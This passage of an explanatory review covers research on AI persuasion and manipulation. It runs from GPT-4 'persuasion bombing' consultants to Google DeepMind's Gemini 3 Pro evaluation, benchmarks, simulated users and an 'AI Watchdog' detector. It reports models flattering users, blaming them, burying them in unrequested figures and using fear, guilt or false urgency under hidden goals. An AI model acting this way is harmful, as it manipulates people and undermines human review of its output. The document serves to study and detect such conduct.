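Many companies rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Steven Randazzo, a researcher at Harvard and Warwick, told MIT Sloan that pharmaceutical executives had recently cited this to him as a reason not to worry. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, he and colleagues including Kate Kellogg and Hila Lifshitz had studied what happens when a person reviews AI output.

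As Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies when consultants questioned its suggestions. The replies escalated in three steps:

1. GPT-4 repeated its recommendation more forcefully, with a flood of supporting statistics.
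2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept its conclusion.
3. If they still persisted, it drew on a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user.

In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data". In other replies, it told consultants their assessment was correct, or wrote about what "we" had found. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their expert judgement. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Giving people more figures than they have time to inspect is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion.

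When consultants objected, GPT-4 often agreed with them in tone but kept its recommendation, so a consultant could come away feeling heard.

Challenging a chatbot is a useful check only if it defends a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and stands by 95% of its answers under challenge whether they are right or wrong. It defends 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so a defended answer is still right 80% of the time and the reviewer has learned nothing from the challenge. If the chatbot conceded half of its wrong answers instead, it would defend 76 right ones and ten wrong ones, and a defended answer would be right 88% of the time. To find out which case GPT-4 resembles, researchers would have to compare its replies on problems it got right with those on problems it got wrong. The published summaries describe no such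 comparison.

They also disagree about the number of participants. Walsh gives 72 consultants, while Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026) gives 244. Both could be right if 244 consultants did the task and 72 of them challenged GPT-4. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this reading, since it would be about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72. In that case, seven in ten consultants never challenged the model. Some of them may have been complacent, and others may have checked its answer in the spreadsheet or already agreed with it.

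A bigger gap is that Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how its replies affected people's judgement. The link between harder challenges and stronger arguments also does not show that one caused the other, because consultants may have pushed hardest where GPT-4 was already firmly defending its answer.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, has further objections. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may concede more readily or argue better. He doubts that the business case had a correct answer, and says that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. The case did have a set solution that graders could use to mark the recommendations, though a solution to an invented business problem is more open to dispute than one in arithmetic. He makes a stronger point when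 he says he thinks language models simply imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. A consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify its recommendation has asked for more arguments, so she shouldn't be surprised to get them. But this still makes questioning the model a poor way to review its recommendation.

Lifshitz's broader claim, that the study compromises the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop, is too strong, because a reviewer can recalculate the figures herself without discussing them with GPT-4. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. A judge that runs on the same model may make the same mistakes, but it doesn't converse with the reviewer, so it can't keep pressing her to accept them.

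The same reviewer can miss some of an AI's errors through inattention and be persuaded to accept others. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in a year. Its reviewer looks closely at half of its output, which contains 50 of the errors, and notices 80% of those, or 40. The AI talks her out of a quarter of her objections, so she corrects 30 errors and 70 get through. If she never gave in to the AI's arguments, she would correct 40. If she looked at everything but gave in as often, she would correct 60. With these invented figures, most of the uncorrected errors are ones she never looked at, so a company that only taught its staff to resist persuasion would be addressing the smaller problem.

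### Risks to oneself and risks to society

People may take a danger seriously and still expect it to happen to somebody else. In 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their own chances of various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they considered themselves less likely than others to suffer misfortunes such as divorce, an early heart attack or losing a job. He called this unrealistic optimism. It resembles third-person perception, but concerns life events rather than the influence of messages.

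Someone might expect AI to destroy many jobs but not her own. She could be right, even if nearly everyone thinks the same. Suppose a firm has 100 workers. Ten are in a department that AI may replace, and each of them has a 50% chance of losing their job. The other 90 each have a 1% chance. The average risk is 5.9%, so 90% of the staff would be right to say that their own risk is below average. In a survey, their answers could look like mass complacency.

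Now suppose that all 100 workers put their own risk at 2%. As a group they expect two job losses when the likely number is about six, so the group is too optimistic. But the 90 in safe jobs have slightly overestimated their risk, and only the other ten have underestimated it. Telling all 100 to worry more would make most of them less accurate.

Surveys that ask people about both society and themselves need the same care, because the two answers can differ without either being wrong. For example, 60% of workers might expect AI to reduce the number of jobs while only 20% fear for their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the 60% would be right, and so would most of the workers who weren't afraid for their own jobs. To identify the complacent ones, researchers would need each person's estimate of their own risk and a good forecast for that person's occupation. The overall gap between the two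 answers would still be useful to know, because people who expect to escape a problem may do little to prepare for it.

### Experiments on concern about AI

Commentators have also debated whether the public worries about the wrong risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Some critics believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. If they are right, warnings about extinction could make people complacent about these harms.

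Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, warnings about existential threats increased fear of those scenarios but did not displace concern about present problems, including bias and job losses, which still worried people much more.

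This is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed amount of worry, at least just after reading some headlines. But survey respondents can say they are very worried about everything at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in the news and in parliament, even if readers remain just as concerned about them.

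In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues write as campaigners who want the public to take part in governing AI. They work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation, and suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate compound growth (they may not expect something that doubles ten times to become about a thousand times larger), and find nothing in an extinction story that connects with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and report that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

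Their advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that nearer harms worry people more. But the most effective campaign message may not give people the most accurate view. Explaining low concern by psychological obstacles also assumes that people should be more concerned. Someone may have no trouble thinking about death or exponential growth and still find the argument that AI could cause human extinction weak.

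*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four texts, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned of the dangers of advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention existential risk.

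Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist new arguments, and that some may be defensive. The survey was too small to support much of this, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Simply comparing two groups of that size on their final ratings of the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks gives a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. In the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved political opinions by about six points out of 100, equivalent to a quarter of a point here. Field's survey could easily have missed an effect of that size, even with the earlier ratings taken into account, so it doesn't show that experts are harder to move than anyone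 else.

Some respondents also had specific objections to what they read. One wrote that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered a dramatic story without evidence. Those readers had at least checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and they may have been right not to change their views.

All three studies used written messages or headlines. Results on tuition fees or conspiracy theories don't establish how well a chatbot could argue that AI is safe, or that it is dangerous. Some people might treat a chatbot as an expert on AI, while others might see it as an interested party.

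### Alarm and the disagreement among experts

Exaggerated alarm, like complacency, is a failure of judgement because a person's concern doesn't match the evidence. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the doubts about climate science that delayed policy, but adds that undue alarm could also lead to bad outcomes and missed opportunities.

Whether someone is complacent about AI depends on how large the risk is, and experts disagree widely about that. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. In an earlier survey that Field cites, roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. Nearly everyone, including most of those researchers, is complacent by Yampolskiy's estimate, while the same researchers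 are alarmists by LeCun's.

In Field's survey, opinions differed most between people who work on AI safety and everyone else. The table shows average agreement before the reading, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
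| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported it, so their averages are at best a rough guide to the views of safety researchers in general. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

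Field thinks that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain much of the scepticism. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew more about it were less likely to consider the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, while those who find the basic premise implausible might reasonably stop early.

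"Complacent" is too crude a label for many of these experts. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a person can think that a 1% chance of disaster deserves serious work and also that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

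Researchers also can't measure calibration here in the usual way, because whether or not an AI catastrophe happens, that single outcome can't show whether a 5% estimate of its probability was good. They can only judge whether the estimate fits the evidence, and experts disagree about that evidence.

Average concern can also hide errors in both directions. Suppose the best estimate of some AI risk were 10%, and half the public put it at zero and the other half at 20%. The average would be right although everybody was wrong. A campaign that raised everyone's estimate by five points would make the first half more accurate and the second half less so. To test whether a message improves people's judgement of AI's dangers, researchers would have to ask about risks with known frequencies, such as how often a particular chatbot answers medical questions incorrectly, and see whether each person's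 estimate moves closer to the true figure.

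## Measuring manipulation by AI systems

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants. It measured how often the model manipulates (propensity) and how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy). The model used manipulative techniques far more often when instructed to, but this often made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded.

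### The experiments on Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a question from 0 to 100, learned more about the question, and then rated their view again.

In the policy experiments, British participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, participants thought they were testing an investment platform and divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy the next morning and a slower one that rarely caused grogginess. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, so participants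 could not have known about them beforehand.

About a third of the participants read about the question by turning over cards with short arguments that favoured one side. Another third discussed it with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest also discussed it with Gemini, which again had a hidden goal but was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques.

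Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Participants could not leave the browser window. This kept them from finding out that the study's charities didn't exist, but it also stopped them from looking up anything Gemini told them, which people can do at home.

The researchers sorted participants by their first rating. Participants who began on the opposite side from the cards or Gemini had "flipped" if their second rating crossed the midpoint. Those who began on the same side, or at exactly 50, had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 had to reach at least 80.

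Participants then had two chances to act on their final view. On policy, they could agree to sign a petition and give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. On finance, they could ask to see an adviser and invest an extra dollar. On health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

### Odds ratios and what changed

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who change divided by the number who don't. If 20 of 100 people change sides after reading cards and 33 of 100 do so after talking to an AI, the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 for the cards and 33/67 = 0.49 for the AI. The odds ratio is 0.49/0.25, or about 2, where 1 would mean no difference. Only 1.65 times as many people changed sides with the AI (33/20), so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean "twice as many people".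 The difference between the two ratios grows as the outcome becomes more common.

The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched. The odds ratios compare each version of Gemini with the cards.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (odds ratio 1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
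| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

On finance, an odds ratio of 3.44 corresponds to just under twice as many people. On health, Gemini without the manipulative instructions was no better than the cards at changing people's minds and worse at strengthening their existing preferences.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health, but this partly reflects the strength of the cards it was compared with. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured option, the share who became much more convinced was higher after talking to the manipulative Gemini about supplements (59%) than about funds (49%). With the cards alone, the share was 58% for health and only 17% for finance, so the odds ratio is 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance. The health cards took the form of reviews by other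 users, which people may have trusted more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

Participants found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because its built-in safeguards on medical subjects kept it close to its instructions.

Actions changed less than opinions. After talking to the manipulative Gemini about a policy, 40% of people agreed to sign the petition, compared with 34% after the cards. About 15% donated, compared with 12%, a difference that could be chance. On health, neither version had a clear effect on either action. On finance, 62% invested the extra dollar, compared with 52% after the cards, a difference unlikely to be chance. However, people could put the dollar into whichever portfolio they had chosen, so Gemini may have made them more willing to back their own decision rather than steered them towards a particular portfolio.

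Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, they were more willing to take the actions, although fewer of them became firmer in their opinions. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the countries where people will use it. But these comparisons pooled everyone in a country, including those who had read the cards. They therefore show that the samples differed in how readily people changed their answers or gave up money, but not whether Gemini had a bigger advantage over the cards in one country than in another. Indian participants also considered different policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with cash payments.

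### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's replies about policy: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (blaming or attacking an out-group), attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt outside sources such as the news. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

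These are shares of replies, so the share of conversations with at least one cue must be higher. If cues fell at random across five replies, about 37% of conversations with the less manipulative version would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵), compared with about 84% for the version with manipulative instructions. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

Although cues became more than three times as common, the share of people who changed sides on a policy rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the main evidence that propensity doesn't predict efficacy, and it comes from one topic. On health, the manipulative instructions raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. The number of cues in those conversations is unknown because the researchers had checked their counting method only on policy. The two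 sets of instructions may have affected Gemini's honesty as well as its use of cues, since one of them told it not to deceive.

People were more likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on outside sources, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. Perhaps fear and guilt put people off, or Gemini may have turned to guilt after its other arguments had failed. The researchers tested many such associations without correcting for their number, and had to revise the results after finding an error in their data, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone can rely on it. If it holds, simply counting manipulative cues would be a misleading way to measure their effect, because appeals to fear and guilt were among the three most common.

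Participants' ratings would have been a poor substitute for counting instances of manipulation. On policy questions, they rated how balanced Gemini was at 3.7 out of 5 when it had only a hidden goal and 3.5 when it was instructed to manipulate them, although it argued for one side in both conditions.

### How reliable an AI judge is

The policy conversations contained more than 10,000 replies, so the researchers used a second language model to count the cues. They gave it a few examples of each cue and then compared its labels with people's.

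The judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples, which outside experts had labelled. It agreed with human labellers on only 57.3% of a harder set, not much better than chance. The harder set had many borderline cases because it consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

People disagree about such cases too. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a small sample, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, and their agreement with the lay labellers was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge has learned something closer to the experts' view. They may be right, but 0.15 is still very low. If people can't agree on whether a reply is manipulative, there is no reliable answer to compare the judge's with.

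These errors matter more when measuring small differences than large ones. The judge flagged only 1.9% of Gemini's replies in simulated conversations where Gemini just had to help someone reach a decision, so false positives on neutral text are rare. Its mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain a rise from 8.8% to 30.3%. But a developer couldn't use it to tell whether a new model's rate had risen from 8% to 10%, because its verdicts on borderline cases are too uncertain.

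Researchers can also use an automated judge to detect bad reasoning. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, ran a fallacy detector on weekly conversations between 770 Italians and chatbots. It flagged 14.5% of the chatbots' messages and 17% of the people's. The people presumably weren't trying to manipulate the chatbots, so a fallacy count alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

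### Tests without human participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few weeks. Many tests of manipulation therefore involve no human participants.

A benchmark gives every model the same prompts and scores the replies. DarkBench (2025) tests for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery, tactics for keeping the user talking, and "sneaking", which includes changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to rephrase. Researchers can rerun it on each new model and compare the scores. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, and no person takes part in a benchmark. DarkBench also scores single replies, so it would miss a model that starts to apologise and flatter only after repeated objections, as GPT-4 did with the business consultants.

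Other tests measure whether a model tries to persuade. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, also from 2025, has a model talk to a simulated user, and a second model scores whether the first tried to change the user's mind, including on harmful subjects. This is a good test of safeguards. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, it would have distinguished GPT-5.2, which usually ignored the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory, from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which usually followed it. But it would not have shown that Claude changed beliefs more than Gemini did. A model that refuses every request to manipulate may also still flatter users when nobody has asked it to persuade them.

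### Simulated people

Developers can quickly estimate how persuasive a model is by asking a simulated user whether it was persuaded. OpenAI's MakeMePay test measures whether one model can get another to hand over money.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on people as part of an experiment on a training game. GPT-4o asked participants for money without offering a specific cause, and after six to ten exchanges they decided whether to pay and how much, up to $100. Of those who had not played the game, 32.4% paid. Fan and colleagues compare this with the success rate of up to 57% that OpenAI reported when both sides were AIs.

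Participants knew that no money would change hands, so people would probably pay even less often with their own savings. But the groups averaged about 46 people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points, and 57% is the highest figure that OpenAI reported. The people who had not played the game had also just watched a video about the history of AI, and they trusted AI less by the end of it. The comparison suggests that an AI is easier to fool than a person, but it doesn't show how much easier.

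In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) gave the same questionnaires and the same messages about climate change and plastic waste to three groups of roughly 1,200. The first group was American adults. In the second, a language model played those same adults, using their real traits and backgrounds. In the third, it played people with invented profiles.

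A standard chat with an AI raised support for climate policies by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real adults, by 5.0 points among their simulated counterparts and by 10.1 points among the invented people. The results for belief in climate change were similar. After adjustment for starting levels, the simulated counterparts ended up 7.5 points higher than the real adults, and the invented people 11.1 points higher. Basing the simulation on real people's traits reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it.

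If simulated people always exaggerated by the same factor, researchers could divide by it, but the simulation may also rank messages in the wrong order. Doudkin and colleagues tested four persuasion strategies on simulated and real people. The strategies with the highest final scores among simulated people tended to have the lowest among real ones, with correlations of about −0.9, though with only four strategies this could be chance. The researchers had chosen these four from a longer list by running 15,000 simulated conversations, so if the simulation ranks strategies wrongly, they may have discarded the ones that would have worked best on real people.

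The exaggeration likely arises because developers train language models to be agreeable, and a simulated person has no long-held opinion to defend. Fan and colleagues add that real people consider what the persuader wants and whether to believe it.

Simulated people may change the persuader's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to simulated participants, 64.5% of its replies contained manipulative cues under the manipulative instructions and 22.3% under the other instructions. Both rates were at least twice those with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. They also pushed Gemini to be more aggressive than ethics rules would allow with real people, which might account for some of the difference.

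### Conversations in ordinary use

Researchers have to study real conversations to learn how often AI systems manipulate people without being asked to, because experiments can't show this. In a 2026 study of disempowerment patterns, Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or by supplying a personal message for the user to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common on personal subjects such as relationships, and users tended to rate conversations with these signs more highly than others.

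Logs of chatbot conversations record people with real problems who chose the subject themselves, unlike experiments on facial recognition policy. But logs have no control group. A woman who sends her sister a message that a chatbot wrote may have wanted to say exactly that, and researchers could find out only from her. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would also miss influence spread over months, such as a slight preference for one side's facts in every answer about politics.

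### What good influence would look like

A chatbot that explains a complicated policy may change someone's mind, and most people would want it to. To judge such cases, researchers need a standard for good influence as well as a list of bad techniques. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard that doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are correct. It compares a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Pollsters ask the citizens for their opinions before and after.

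The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as tax, voting rules, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with the model, which was not instructed to persuade them. The rest talked with it about travel.

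Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. This link was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked with the AI about travel showed no sign of this link, so it must have come from discussing the proposals, not from using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

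In other respects, the conversations did not resemble deliberation. The polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it unchanged. The polls had also drawn opinions together, whereas opinions spread out slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that sycophancy may be responsible, because a chatbot might agree with each user where a fellow citizen would argue.

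A comparison with deliberation could catch accurate but one-sided information, which cue counts miss. If citizens who had heard both sides of the argument about a congestion charge stayed evenly divided, while users of a chatbot that gave only favourable facts moved strongly in favour, the difference would show that something was wrong. The overall correlation might not reveal the problem, because it can stay high across 65 proposals even if a chatbot slants one or two of them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one, and worrying most about those that benefit the company behind the model.

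A match with the polls doesn't prove that the influence was fair, since a chatbot could frighten people into supporting a policy they would also have supported after calm discussion. A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either, because the chatbot may draw on information that the poll's organisers left out of the briefing material, or the facts may have changed since the poll. The researchers had to leave out immigration because the facts had changed. They also advise against training models to reproduce the polls' results.

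### Company thresholds and European law

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm on a large scale. In November, the company used early results from its experiments in the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

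The experiments can inform that judgement but can't settle it. The odds ratio of 3.44 on finance concerns imaginary money and a comparison with cards that persuaded few people. To estimate severe harm from that result, the company has to make assumptions about things the study didn't measure: how many people would ask a model for such advice, how long the effect would last, and who would be giving the model hidden goals.

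Companies don't all treat persuasion as this kind of risk. When OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules on how models should behave and how customers may use them.

An experiment like Google DeepMind's can't directly show that a system breaks Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, because the article has a significant-harm test and researchers may not inflict significant harm on their participants. Akbulut and colleagues measured small losses instead, partly because they argued that many small harms could add up to a large one across a society. A regulator would probably need other evidence, such as complaints, company records or logs of real conversations.

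The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess before release. Developers still have a good deal of freedom in how they test for it, so their choices can change the result. For example, a developer testing Gemini with a hidden goal would have found it less effective than the cards if the topic was health and the cards were persuasive, but the same model would have looked like a powerful manipulator on finance, where the cards were weak.

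## Detecting manipulation, and whether warnings and training help

Testing before release can't catch every manipulative chatbot, so people also need protection while they use one. Researchers have tried labels, warnings, training, and software that monitors the conversation. Several of these made people less likely to follow an AI, but few experiments have tested whether they also help people tell good information from bad.

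### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Flagging means pointing out a manipulative message when it appears. Awareness is the sense, usually reported afterwards, that somebody was trying to manipulate you. Resistance means not believing or doing what the AI pushes for. Discernment is how much more a person accepts true claims than false ones. A person can show one of these without another. For example, a shopper may recognize a sales pitch and buy the camera anyway, or ignore the pitch without noticing that it was one.

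Resistance is the easiest of the four to mistake for good judgement. Suppose a woman accepts 70% of the true claims she reads and 40% of the false ones, so her discernment is 30 percentage points. After a warning, she accepts 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. She believes fewer falsehoods, but her discernment is still 30 points because her acceptance of true and false claims fell by the same 10 points.

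When a warning makes a reader equally distrustful of true and false claims, whether it helps her depends on how much of what she reads is true. If 90 of every 100 claims are true, it leads her to reject nine more true claims for every additional false one. If a scammer runs the chatbot and nearly everything it says is false, distrusting all of it protects her. Most people use chatbots that are usually right, so good protection would make them less likely to accept false claims without making them less likely to accept true ones.

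### A watchdog for conversations

In *AI Watchdog*, a preregistered experiment from August 2026, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues measured flagging, awareness and resistance in the same people. They built an animated dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a reply looks manipulative.

The 150 American participants planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot. At ten fixed points, hidden instructions made it use one of five manipulative patterns: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human memories or feelings, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraging the user to risk something like their health or privacy. In one case, it praised a hotel as "a boutique gem" and described the alternative in one plain sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had lower ratings. Participants made a choice after each such reply,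 and compliance is how often they chose what the chatbot favoured.

A separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each exchange for the patterns, using written definitions of them. When it found one, the dog barked, named the suspected pattern and asked the participant to think again about the reply, without declaring it manipulative. One group could dismiss these alerts, and another had to type an answer before continuing. Two other groups got no alerts but read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The control group got neither alerts nor a briefing. Everyone could click a flag beside any reply they thought was manipulative.

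| Condition (30 people each) | Compliance | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alerts lowered compliance by a statistically significant amount. Half of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the people who got these alerts. But the alerts didn't measurably increase flagging or awareness. When asked afterwards to rate how present manipulation had been from 1 to 7, people who got dismissible alerts averaged 3.12 and the control group 3.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply.

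The low flagging rate may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. People who had just seen an alert had little reason to click a flag as well, and the control group had not been told what to look for. The awareness ratings are harder to explain, since people who saw about 13 alerts each should have reported more manipulation than people who saw none. Perhaps they thought many of the alerts were wrong.

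Recognizing a pattern didn't reliably protect people from it either. They flagged claims of human experience most often, 14% of the time, but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged only 4% of flattering replies and followed 77% of the suggestions in those, the highest share for any pattern.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that requiring a written answer would protect people best. It didn't, but the nine-point gap between the two kinds of alert could be chance. Taken together, the 60 people who read a briefing complied about 12 points less often than the control group, with a margin of error of roughly eight points, so the experiment doesn't show that briefings fail. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive evidence that briefings help.

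Lower compliance doesn't always mean better decisions. The expensive hotel was bad advice, but a suggestion that follows a compliment may be good, and someone who resists the manipulation by rejecting it may miss a museum they would have enjoyed. The compliance figures also cover only the manipulative replies, so they can't show whether the alerts made people reject the chatbot's ordinary suggestions too.

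### How often detectors raise false alarms

The researchers chose Llama after testing nine open models on 90 replies each, 30 of them manipulative by design. Llama missed two of the 30 and raised five false alarms on the other 60. It is hard to keep both misses and false alarms low. One of the other models caught every manipulative reply but also flagged 54 of the 60 ordinary ones. Another raised only three false alarms but missed half of the manipulative replies.

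Llama did worse in the experiment itself. It flagged about 87% of the replies with planned manipulation but also about a quarter of the others, so roughly a third of its flags were on replies with no planned manipulation. A few of those flags may have been right, because the chatbot could have manipulated people without being instructed to. But when two of the researchers read a sample of the replies with no planned manipulation, each found manipulation in only 2%.

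False alarms would be a much bigger problem outside the experiment, because more than a third of the chatbot's replies in the experiment were manipulative by design. If only 5% of an ordinary chatbot's replies were manipulative, then out of 1,000 replies, a detector with the same error rates would catch about 44 of the 50 manipulative ones and raise about 233 false alarms on the other 950. Only one alert in six would be right. Even at the lower error rates from the selection test, most alerts would be false. Users would probably learn to ignore the dog, since people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

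Other detectors have similar weaknesses. Fan and colleagues conclude from earlier work that overt AI persuasion is fairly easy to detect automatically, but subtle cues are still hard to detect. The AI judge that Google DeepMind used on Gemini also did well on clear examples and poorly on borderline ones. Like cue counts, these systems can miss a chatbot that misleads people by leaving facts out.

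Nobody knows how much of the watchdog's benefit came from detecting manipulation, because no condition tested random alerts, which might also have made people more careful. If random alerts worked as well, the watchdog's alerts would have been a general reminder to be cautious, with the same risk as any other blanket warning that people would reject good advice.

A detector also has to scan every conversation. In the experiment, the researchers ran the detector on a server they controlled, but they argue that a public version should run on the user's device. A company that could see which people follow a chatbot's suggestions most readily would know whom to target.

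### Labels that name the author

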